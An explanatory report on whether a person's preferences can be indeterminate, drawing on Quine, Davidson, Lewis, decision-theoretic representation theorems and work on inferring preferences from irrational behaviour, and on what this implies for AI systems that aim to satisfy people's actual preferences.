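# Indeterminate preferences as an alignment target: what an AI should do when several interpretations of a person fit equally well

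## What it means for a person's preferences to be indeterminate

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that act as people want, or as they have reason to want. People who work on it disagree about what such a system should aim at. One well-known answer, which this report calls the actual-preference target, is that it should satisfy the preferences people actually have rather than those they ought to have.

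A person's preferences are indeterminate if several accounts of what she wants fit everything about her equally well and no further fact makes one of them right. This differs from the more familiar case of ignorance, in which there is a right account that nobody has found yet. An ignorant AI can in principle learn the right account by watching longer or asking better questions. Where preferences are indeterminate, there is nothing more to find, and an instruction to satisfy them is to that extent incomplete. The reasons for thinking this could happen come from the philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who were writing about translation and the mind decades before anyone proposed preferences as an alignment target.

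### The actual-preference target

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known statement of the target in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as it can, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. Russell uses "preferences" to cover anything a person might care about, including the far future. The second principle is important for safety because a machine that does not know what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it. But a machine that is uncertain in this way spreads its probability over candidate preferences, which assumes that one of the candidates is true.

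Versions of the target are common in practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a "preferentist" approach that they think dominates the field. For a system that serves one person, it means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible. They say it underlies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Both methods represent what people want by a single numerical function. Tan and colleagues think this is a mistake, because preferences change, vary with context and rest on deeper reasons, and they would instead align systems with the norms of a social role. Indeterminacy is a separate problem, which arises even if preferences are the right target.

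A moral nihilist, who holds that no state of the world is better than any other except in somebody's eyes, could still want an AI to aim at people's preferences. She cannot ask engineers to build in the true values, because she thinks there are none. But she and everyone else want things, and that seems to be a psychological fact. She may adopt the target because she happens to want people to get what they want, or because she sees it as a bargain that people with different aims could accept. Neither motive commits her to saying that satisfied preferences are good.

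For a nihilist about value, the alignment target depends entirely on facts about psychology. Someone who believes in objective value and finds two equally good accounts of what a patient wants could choose the account on which the patient's life goes better. The nihilist can't choose that way, so if the psychological facts don't settle what the patient prefers, the nihilist's target is indeterminate too.

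### Quine's two manuals

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met. She has no interpreter, knows no related language, and can observe only what strikes a speaker's senses and how he responds. A rabbit runs past, he says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether he assents. She also has to work out his words for yes and no, which she can do by repeating his own remarks to him and seeing which of two candidate words he answers with. If he assents to "Gavagai?" at the same sights that would prompt her to assent to "Rabbit?", she has real evidence for her translation of the whole sentence.

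Most sentences are not like this. To translate them, the translator must divide the stream of sound into words and match each word or construction with an English one, and she has much less evidence for these matches. The word "gavagai", for example, might apply to rabbits or to brief temporal stages of rabbits, since whenever one is present, so is the other. She could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to decide which of the speaker's phrases means "is the same as". If she translates a certain phrase that way, she will conclude from his answers that gavagais are rabbits, but if she translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", she will conclude from the same answers that they are stages. She can change her translation of one expression and still fit his answers equally well by adjusting her translation of another.

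Quine thought that someone could do this for a whole language and produce two complete translation manuals. Both would fit everything any speaker says or would say under any circumstances, yet they would give incompatible English translations of countless sentences. He did not produce such a pair, which would require translating a whole language a second time from scratch. Instead, he asked readers to reflect on the kind of data available. His claim that complete rival manuals exist therefore rests on an argument without a worked example, and a sceptic may reasonably want to see one before accepting it.

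If rival translation manuals do exist, the evidence leaves the choice between them open. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that physics is in the same position, since rival theories can always fit the observations, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees and tables. Quine's reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reconstructs it, imagines two translators who already accept the same theory of nature, including all the physical facts. They can still credit the speaker with different beliefs, and nothing in their shared theory rules out either attribution. Quine was also a physicalist who held that there is no real difference without a physical difference. On his view, then, the translators do not even have "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". George, in *Quine’s Indeterminacy*, states the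 doctrine this way: if there is one correct way of assigning meanings to another person's sentences, there are many equally correct ways.

The step from "the evidence does not decide" to "there is no fact" therefore requires, besides rival translation manuals, both physicalism and the claim that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak. Many philosophers accept physicalism but resist the second claim, because a brain contains much that never shows in speech. Quine considered a version of this objection, that a bilingual has the right translation written into his nerves. He granted that the bilingual has *a* translation there, but answered that a second bilingual could have a conflicting one while speaking both languages exactly as the first does. This is a fair answer to the claim that the nerves of bilinguals must agree, but it leaves open whether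 other facts about the brain bear on what a speaker means.

The argument does not depend on the speaker being foreign or unfamiliar. Quine observed that someone perverse enough could refuse to take a compatriot's English at face value and attribute to him views nobody had imagined, and that this interpretation could still fit every response he would ever give.

### Davidson's three unknowns

Quine's translation manuals concern words, and Davidson extended the problem to the rest of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he starts from the idea that an interpreter must know what a speaker believes to work out what his sentences mean, and must know what they mean to work out what he believes. Suppose a woman regularly calls emeralds "blue". She may see their colour as everyone does and use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about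 emeralds. Both interpretations fit what she says, because each combines a different meaning of "blue" with a different belief about emeralds.

Davidson explained an action by a desire and a belief. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will give it. Decision theory assigns numbers to both attitudes. For each option, it multiplies how much she wants each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, then adds up the products. It assumes she chooses the option with the largest sum. An observer who knew either her beliefs or her desires could work out the other from her choices. If he knows neither, he may be unable to tell a strong desire with a weak belief from a weak desire with a strong belief, because both can lead to the same choices.

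If we ask her what she prefers, we still have to interpret her answer. Frank Ramsey had developed a standard method for inferring degrees of belief and desire from a person's choices among gambles. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, report that Davidson rejected this method for his purposes because the experimenter must describe the gambles in sentences the subject understands, and so must already understand her language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that a theory of interpretation must interpret a speaker's utterances and specify his beliefs at the same time, and he modelled such a theory on decision theory. On this view, an interpreter must work out belief, desire and meaning together from the person's behaviour.

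Targeting a person's actual preferences is awkward because an AI has to interpret what she says as well as what she chooses. What she says she wants is usually the best evidence of her preferences, and a sensible AI would rely on it heavily. Asking her gives the AI more data than watching her alone, and often much better data, but it doesn't give the AI direct access to her preferences.

### Lewis's question

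Lewis gives his interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including those that can't be observed from the outside. If several interpretations still fit equally well, the interpreter's limited access to those facts can't be the reason.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks us to imagine that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including his movements, the sounds he makes, the charge and mass of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how he would have behaved had things gone differently. From these facts we must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, about which we know nothing at the outset. Lewis stressed that the all-knowing interpreter is a way of dramatising the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", not a practical method. The question is what about the physical facts makes it true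 that Karl wants one thing and not another.

The question presupposes, as Lewis made explicit, that two men who are exactly alike physically cannot differ in what they want. So where the physical facts don't settle what Karl wants, nothing else does, and what he wants is indeterminate. Two physically identical Karls might share an indeterminacy, with two interpretations equally correct for each of them, but the two men would still not differ. In his 1983 postscripts to the paper, Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically by asking about the facts concerning Karl alone.

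Lewis's data already include what a brain scan would show, so a scan offers no way out of the indeterminacy, as it might seem to if an interpreter had only Quine's data on speech dispositions. An AI with a perfect map of someone's brain would still need principles for inferring from the firing of her neurons that she doubts something or does not care about it. Lewis proposed several. The two most important here, both taken from common sense, are a principle of charity, by which an interpreter should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have, and a principle that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reason for what he does. Lewis and Davidson disagreed about how tightly such principles constrain an interpretation and how much indeterminacy remains.

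### Two views of what a desire is

Lewis meant his principles to explain what having a desire consists in, not to serve as rules of thumb for detecting desires that are there anyway. On his account, common-sense psychology implicitly defines belief and desire, and a person's system of beliefs and desires is whatever system more or less conforms to its principles. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them.

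The opposing view, realism about desires, is that desires are inner states whose nature doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to want something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence-like representation in the head. Other realists tie the content of thoughts and desires to conscious experience. For both, the best interpretation of a person is good evidence of what she wants, but it can be wrong. If two interpretations fit equally well, one of them may still be true. An interpretationist can't treat the tie this way, because she thinks there is no fact beyond the interpretations that could make one of them true and the other false.

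The word "realism" causes some confusion in this literature. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use it for any view on which there is a fact of the matter about what someone believes, desires and means, and they count Lewis's interpretationism as realist in that sense. This is consistent, because if the principles single out one interpretation of Karl, an interpretationist can say it is a fact that Karl has the desires it assigns him. Interpretationism allows indeterminacy but doesn't guarantee it, and the inner-state view doesn't rule it out, since someone's inner states might be too disorderly to count clearly as doubt or as indifference. Still, an interpretationist can move much more easily from a tie between interpretations to the conclusion that there is no fact of the matter.

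An *interpretation* of a person explains her behaviour by assigning her beliefs, desires of different strengths, and a way of choosing. It is *admissible* if it fits all the evidence and meets every accepted constraint at least as well as any rival. A question about her preferences is *underdetermined* if the available evidence does not settle it, though more evidence might reveal a fact that does. It is *indeterminate* if no fact settles it, so that admissible interpretations give different answers and none of those answers is the correct one.

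### Ana and the health test

Ana's doctor sometimes offers her health tests. Each test has a true chance *p* of helping her and causes her an amount of dread *c*. She always accepts a test when ten times *p* exceeds *c*, and otherwise declines. Last week she declined a scan with a 0.2 chance of helping and a dread of 5, since ten times 0.2 is only 2. She would have accepted it if the chance had been 0.8.

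Here are three interpretations of her. In each, she takes the test if the benefit as she sees it outweighs the dread.

| Reading | Value she puts on the benefit | Chance she believes in | Weight she gives the future | She accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 100 | *p*/10 | 1 | 100 × *p*/10 > *c* |
| Unconcerned | 10 | *p* | 1 | 10 × *p* > *c* |
| Procrastinator | 100 | *p* | 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 × *p* > *c* |

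The Doubter cares a great deal about her health but thinks tests are a tenth as likely to help as they really are. The Unconcerned woman estimates the chances correctly but cares a tenth as much about her health. The Procrastinator values her health as much as the Doubter does and estimates the chances correctly, but she gives future things a tenth of the weight of present ones, and the dread comes now while the benefit comes later. Each condition in the last column simplifies to 10*p* > *c*, so all three readings predict the same choice at every value of *p* and *c*, and observing more choices of this kind will never distinguish them. We can infer from her choices only the product of three numbers (the value, the ratio of believed chance to true chance, and the weight on the future), and that product is 10 on every reading.

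The Doubter values the benefit at 100 and the Unconcerned woman values it at 10. Because all three readings measure dread on the same scale, the two differ over how much dread the benefit is worth. Choices do leave the zero and the unit of a person's utility function open, and Lewis fixed both arbitrarily, but changing the units, as from inches to centimetres, would not remove this difference.

When asked why she turned down the scan, Ana says, "It wouldn't do much for me." On the Doubter reading, she means that it probably wouldn't work. On the Unconcerned reading, she means that the kind of good it does matters little to her, and on the Procrastinator reading, that it would do little for her now. If she repeats the doctor's figure of 0.2 when he asks her, the Doubter reading requires us to treat this as politeness or recitation, which sounds strained. But by stipulation, her other remarks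 strain the other two readings just as much. Everything she says can be read to fit each interpretation, and none fits better overall than the others.

This stipulation would probably fail for a real woman. A small bet on whether the scan would help, paid in cash the same day, might show that she is the Doubter, who should refuse odds that the other two would take. Offering her the same benefit today instead of next year might show that she is the Procrastinator. The doctor could also explain the statistics and see whether she changes her mind. Any of these tests might show that one reading fits better, and someone who had not tried them should call Ana's preferences underdetermined and keep looking. In her case, we stipulate that each reading can accommodate every new result if we adjust another part of it, as a new translation of "is the same as" rescued the rabbit stages, and that the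 adjusted readings still fit equally well. Whether any real person is like this remains open, but Ana's case lets us ask what would follow if someone were.

A harder objection to answer is that Ana herself must know whether she distrusts the test or just does not care, because she can tell from the inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, raised a general form of this objection against Quine. They argued that if meaning is indeterminate for foreigners, it is indeterminate for the speaker too, and then she does not know what she herself means. An interpretationist can reply that an interpretation has to cover Ana's inner commentary too, and that each interpretation credits her with knowing the attitudes it assigns to her. This reply keeps the case consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks introspection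 reaches desires directly. That person should conclude that Ana's attitude is determinate and that the rest of us do not know what it is.

If we accept the stipulation, the doctor's scan poses a problem for the AI that Ana has asked to look after her interests. The true chance is 0.2. If the Doubter knew the facts, she would put the scan's benefit at 20, well above her dread of 5, and would want to go. The Unconcerned woman already knows the facts, puts the benefit at 2, and wants to stay at home. The Procrastinator puts it at 20 or 2, depending on whether her neglect of the future is part of what she wants or a fault in how she chooses. The AI is instructed to satisfy Ana's actual preferences, but if all three readings are admissible, it is unclear which preferences those are.

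## How to build rival interpretations of the same behaviour

The three readings of Ana's behaviour tie because we chose the numbers to make them tie. But most general results in decision theory and computer science suggest that ties are not confined to small examples, and that several interpretations can remain even when an interpreter knows all of a person's choices. He can attribute different beliefs to her and still fit her choices by changing the desires he attributes to her, or attribute different desires and change his account of how she chooses. He can also change the scale on which he measures desire, or how he describes her options.

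### Trading belief against desire

A representation theorem starts from a person's preferences, which are only a ranking. It shows that if the ranking meets certain conditions, called axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function on which she always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. An interpreter can then treat the probabilities as her degrees of belief and the utilities as the strengths of her desires. He would like there to be exactly one such pair.

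Davidson and Lewis both relied on a theorem about Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. The mathematician Bolker (1967) presented the theorem to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. In Jeffrey's theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "I am promoted", by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. Each proposition covers many specific outcomes, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is if the proposition is true.

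Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the axioms. Besides the usual requirements of order and continuity, they are averaging and impartiality. The averaging axiom requires that if a person prefers A to B, and they cannot both be true, then "A or B" falls between them in her ranking. The impartiality axiom concerns a test of equal probability. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B but not between either of them and C, and no two of the three can be true together. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, because otherwise the combination containing the likelier one would be further from C in her ranking. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever C we use.

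The test works only for propositions she ranks equally. If she prefers A to B, we can infer much less from her ranking about which she thinks likelier, and Bolker's uniqueness theorem specifies how much less. Suppose a proposition has probability *P* and utility *U*, and something certain, such as "it will rain or it won't", has utility 0. For any number *k* that makes 1 + *kU* positive for every proposition in her ranking, we can replace each probability by *P* × (1 + *kU*) and each utility by *U* / (1 + *kU*), and the new pair will fit her preferences exactly as well as the old one. The factor 1 + *kU* cancels when we multiply the new probability by the new utility, so her preferences fix the product of probability and utility, up to a choice of unit, but not the probability or the utility separately.

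Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about her job, and cares only whether she is promoted, stays where she is, or loses it. Setting *k* at a quarter turns the first of these readings into the second:

| | Promotion | No change | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| First reading: utility | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Second reading: probability | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Second reading: utility | 1.33 | 0 | −4 |
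| Product, on both readings | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

On the first reading, she thinks promotion is less likely than no change, and would dislike dismissal as much as she would like promotion. On the second, she thinks promotion is the most likely result, and would dislike dismissal three times as much as she would like promotion. Both readings imply the same preferences between any pieces of news we could give her. For example, on both she is indifferent between hearing "you will be either promoted or dismissed" and hearing "nothing will change". But an assistant that knew the true chances might advise her differently about insuring against dismissal, depending on which reading it used.

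Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that this is a problem for Davidson's method. Davidson's interpreter first uses Karla's preferences among sentences to work out which ones she holds true. He then chooses meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible, which is Davidson's version of charity. Suppose that she holds a sentence true when its probability is above about 0.5. One probability function that fits her preferences gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another that fits equally well reverses them. The interpreter will look for meanings that make the first sentence true if he uses the first function, and the second sentence true if he uses the other. He can't use charity to choose between the functions, because he has to settle on one before he knows which sentences to be charitable about. Moving the threshold would only shift the problem to other sentences.

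They state the general result a little too broadly. They claim that for any two logically independent propositions, provided neither product of probability and utility is close to zero, the interpreter can find two probability functions that disagree about which is likelier. Bolker's formula doesn't allow this if Karla values the two propositions equally, because it then multiplies both probabilities by the same number and their ratio stays fixed. Their own example pairs a successful career with snow in London and with snow in Copenhagen. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, her preferences do settle which she thinks more likely. Even for propositions she values differently, *k* can change the probabilities only within limits. In the job example, the probability of promotion can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6, but the probability of no change stays at 0.4. Rival readings can still disagree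 widely about the relative probabilities of outcomes she values differently, which are the outcomes an AI most needs to understand.

### What it takes to separate the two

We could try to settle the job example by offering the woman a choice between £100 if she is promoted and £100 if nothing changes. Leonard Savage's decision theory derives a unique probability function from comparisons of this kind, but only by assuming that people have preferences over a much larger set of options. As Broome explains, Jeffrey's propositions keep whatever probabilities the person gives them, whereas Savage's theory lets any outcome be attached to any event. It can therefore require her to rank a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, even though a coin toss can't do that.

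Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem of this kind fails the interpreter in at least one of three ways, which they call a trilemma:

- **Underdetermination.** The theorem leaves several probability functions that disagree about which propositions the person thinks likelier. Jeffrey's theory has this problem.
- **Inapplicability.** The axioms demand more than any actual person's preferences satisfy. Savage's theory requires, for every outcome, an act that would produce that outcome whatever happened. Later authors reduced the requirement to two such acts, but Karla would still need to rank an act with the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.
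- **Inaccessibility.** The theorem uses facts about the person's mind that the interpreter could not work out from the physical facts. James Joyce obtained a unique probability function by adding to Jeffrey's theory a separate ranking of how confident a person is in each proposition. But her preferences don't reveal that ranking, so the interpreter would have to know part of what he is trying to find out. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would show which of the two conditionals she prefers.

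Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem if a person's utilities have no limit, because Bolker's transformation then leaves her probabilities unchanged. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the condition this way: for any given thing, there is something she would prefer. Broome's stricter account requires her utilities to be unlimited in both directions, so that any transformation with a non-zero *k* would give some proposition a negative probability. A ranking with no best and no worst item isn't enough, because its utilities might approach a limit without reaching it.

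This assumption would be hard for an interpretationist to defend. It is doubtful that people's desires are unlimited, and it would be odd if nobody could have definite beliefs unless their desires were unlimited. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also mention the St Petersburg paradox, in which someone with unlimited utilities must put infinite value on a gamble whose prizes grow fast enough. That objection has less force here because, as Broome points out, constructing the gamble requires us to choose each prize's probability, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't permit.

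Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, and conclude that decision theory cannot show how the physical facts determine it. They allow that a better theory might be found, but think this unlikely. Someone who doubts that there is such a fact could accept all their mathematics and say that Karla's beliefs are themselves indeterminate.

The trilemma is also less of a problem for an engineer than for an interpretationist. An AI that already speaks Karla's language can offer her bets or ask which of two things she thinks more likely, and it can use a theory that fits her only roughly. It then relies on some interpretation of her words and on the assumption that she answers and bets as the theory predicts.

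### Trading desire against the planner

So far the interpreter has assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. But people procrastinate, misjudge risks and act on impulse, so the interpreter also has to decide how far a person's choices fall short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how many more interpretations this allows.

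A person's *policy* is what she does in every situation she could face. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. A *planner* turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her good sense and all her biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her if the planner, applied to that reward function, returns her actual policy. The setup assumes that the observer already knows her policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would tell him nothing new.

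Three compatible pairs are easy to construct for anybody. Here they are for Ana, with the scan's chance of helping at 0.2 or 0.8:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To do exactly what she does: reward 1 for declining at 0.2 and for accepting at 0.8, and 0 for doing otherwise | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action has reward 0 | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
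| Reversed | Not to do what she does: reward −1 for her actual choices, and 0 for doing otherwise | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The indifferent pair's fixed routine would produce the same behaviour with any other reward function. So without some assumption about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly an AI could then serve the person. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

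Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out contrived accounts like these three of Ana. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Running the planner on the reward function in a compatible pair produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But someone who has the policy can build any of the three pairs with a few more lines of code. The rational pair, for instance, needs only "reward 1 for what the policy does, otherwise 0" and "take the highest reward". All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

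A similar argument applies to whatever account of Ana we find most sensible. If we reverse everything she wants and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, her behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives an AI almost no basis for deciding whether Ana wants to be healthy or wants to be ill and consistently acts against that desire.

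A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of human beings has the one-character name "0", making that account the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a pair or extracting its policy, add no more than a constant *c* to the length. They leave it to intuition how small *c* must be. In the reports NIPS (2018) published on *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one referee objected that the submitted version allowed the constant to be large, in which case an enormous number of pairs would count as among the simplest. The published version still gives no upper limit, but the assumption seems mild because each of these operations takes only a few lines in an ordinary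 programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the three contrived ones. Their arguments are informal. A sensible account has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. These reasons are good but not conclusive. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would leave the sensible account tied with the others and so still wouldn't select it.

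Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy, and so are the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs. But someone could get around this by using one contrived pair for half of the situations and another for the rest.

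Examining the computation behind a person's behaviour may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants to please him by losing and infers from his manner that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases but the computation differs, so an observer who could read it might see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would first have to know which parts of the computation represent the cards and which represent Bob. Those parts aren't labelled in a human brain, so the observer faces Lewis's question about Karl again.

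Their own recommendation is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which planners and rewards are plausible, and infer the rest from behaviour. Later researchers have studied how much ambiguity is left once someone assumes a particular kind of planner:

- *Rational inattention.* In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the person maximises expected utility but finds it costly to gather information. If she chooses badly, she may care little about the result or may find it hard to learn about. Her choices yield a set of possible pairs of utilities and information costs, not a single pair.
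- *Unusual discounting.* Standard models discount the future exponentially, so that each further month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount in other ways, as much behavioural research suggests we do. They proved that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for her.
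- *Learning.* Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, considered someone who begins by acting badly and improves with practice. Under some assumptions about how she improves, they could guarantee that an observer would learn her preferences to a certain standard, and under others they proved that no such guarantee is possible.

These results are useful to anyone building a system that learns preferences, but they don't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Even the positive results hold only if the person has the kind of planner the researcher assumed. Behaviour alone cannot confirm this assumption, because the reversed account fits the same behaviour equally well.

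### Changing the utility scale

Some differences between interpretations are much less troubling. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, points out that adding the same constant to all of a person's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of their choices. Adding 50 to the utility of every outcome raises the expected utility of every option by 50, and doubling the utility of every outcome doubles the expected utility of every option, so the same option still has the highest expected utility.

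Other changes to the utilities alter the choices they predict. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed outcome with utility 5 to an even chance of 8 or 0, which has an expected utility of 4. If we square the utilities, the guaranteed outcome is worth 25 and the gamble 32, so the squared utilities predict the opposite choice. Squaring keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and choices under risk depend on those gaps.

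Davidson compared the indeterminacy of interpretation to the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which record the same temperatures with a different zero and unit. Converting between them preserves the ratio between any two temperature differences. The comparison therefore fits a change of utility scale, but not the theorem that he and Lewis relied on, which also allows the ratios between utility differences to change. In the job example, the gap between promotion and no change equals the gap between no change and dismissal on the first reading, but is only a third as large on the second.

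The choice of scale matters when we compare one person's desires with another's. Williams imagines two men, one who hates nearly everything and one who enjoys nearly everything, whose utilities for all outcomes differ only by a constant. They make the same choices, the first picking the least bad option and the second the most delightful. An AI that serves only one of them can ignore the difference when it ranks his options.

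### Redescribing the outcomes

An interpreter also has to decide what a person is choosing between. Broome made this point with a man called Maurice, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses the case at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

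Maurice's preferences seem quite reasonable, but they are circular, so no utilities for home, Rome and mountaineering can fit them. The interpreter can make them consistent by splitting "home" into two outcomes, and might give staying at home without cowardice a utility of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1, and staying at home out of cowardice 0. Maurice then always chooses the outcome with the higher utility.

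This method can make anyone's preferences consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. Filipović does the same for an investor who says that he cares only about returns but whose preferences among three car makers' shares are circular. If we may always split outcomes like this, requiring consistency rules nothing out, and an interpreter can never use circular preferences as evidence that something is wrong with a person's planner.

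Broome's solution was to limit the descriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would pass this test, but the mere fact that the alternative was Renault would not. On Broome's view, which differences pass depends on what can make an outcome better or worse, and the moral nihilist has no such standard. She could say that a difference counts if the person cares about it, but she needed the interpretation to find out what the person cares about.

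Even people who accept Broome's test may find it hard to apply. Filipović, following José Luis Bermúdez, supposes that Maurice would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. To decide whether feeling silly counts, we have to know whether it makes the outcome worse, but that seems to depend on whether Maurice may reasonably treat the outcomes as different, which is what the test was meant to settle. Filipović would give up the finer descriptions altogether and accept that rules such as transitivity (which forbids circular preferences) do not apply everywhere.

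*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues, in a different reply to Broome, that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This may be a good defence of decision theory as an account of rational choice, but it doesn't help an interpreter, who has to supply the description.

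### Where Ana's readings belong

If the Procrastinator's neglect of the future comes from her planner, she and the Unconcerned woman differ in both desires and planners, and these differences offset each other to produce the same behaviour. If the neglect is part of what she wants, both women choose well by their own standards and differ only in their desires.

All three readings measure dread in the same units, so a change of scale can't turn one into another. None of them depends on redescribing outcomes either, though we could easily add one that did. On that reading, Ana values good health at 100, but only at 10 if she owes it to a medical test.

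The Doubter thinks a test is less likely to help than the Unconcerned woman does, but she cares more about the benefit, so the products of probability and value match. By Bolker's theorem, however, the two readings cannot both fit a complete ranking of Ana's preferences in Jeffrey's sense. Take two tests that cause the same dread, one with a true 0.2 chance of helping and one with 0.8, and suppose Ana thinks she is equally likely to have either. On the Unconcerned reading, she thinks the first test is four times as likely as the second to do nothing for her (0.8 against 0.2). On the Doubter reading, she thinks it is only slightly more likely (0.98 against 0.92). A useless test is equally unwelcome whichever test it is, and preferences fix the relative probabilities of equally unwelcome outcomes. Her full ranking of possible news would therefore separate the two readings, even though her decisions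 to accept or decline tests cannot. To make both readings fit that ranking, we would have to change something else in one of them, such as the planner or the description of the outcomes.

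## How to tell indeterminacy from ignorance

Suppose an AI has ruled out the Procrastinator and must decide whether to book Ana's scan. On the Doubter reading, booking it would be worth 15 to her if she knew the facts (a benefit of 20 less a dread of 5). On the Unconcerned reading, it would be worth −3 (a benefit of 2 less a dread of 5). If the AI doesn't know which reading is right and thinks them equally likely, booking has an expected value of 6, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A question that would reveal the right reading is worth asking, because the AI could then book the scan only if Ana is the Doubter. That policy has an expected value of 7.5, which is 1.5 units more than booking without asking.

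If Ana's attitude is indeterminate, there is no right reading for her answer to reveal, so asking her in order to find it is pointless. It also becomes unclear what the probabilities mean, because assigning a probability of one half to Ana's being the Doubter assumes that she either is or isn't. The AI could still give each reading a weight, but it would have to base the weights on something other than how likely each reading is to be true.

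An AI that mistakes ignorance for indeterminacy will stop looking, and may choose arbitrarily when Ana could have told it what she wanted. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep asking, and may take her eventual answer for a preference she already had when its own questions produced that answer.

### Reasons to think there is a fact after all

Lewis distinguished two ways that interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires might tie, and accepted only one. Sometimes the person's attitudes are a muddle, so no interpretation meets every constraint and several compromises are equally good. Lewis found this kind of indeterminacy hard to deny, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could differ about a person's beliefs and desires and both meet every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that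 the known constraints allowed this, he said, the proof would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

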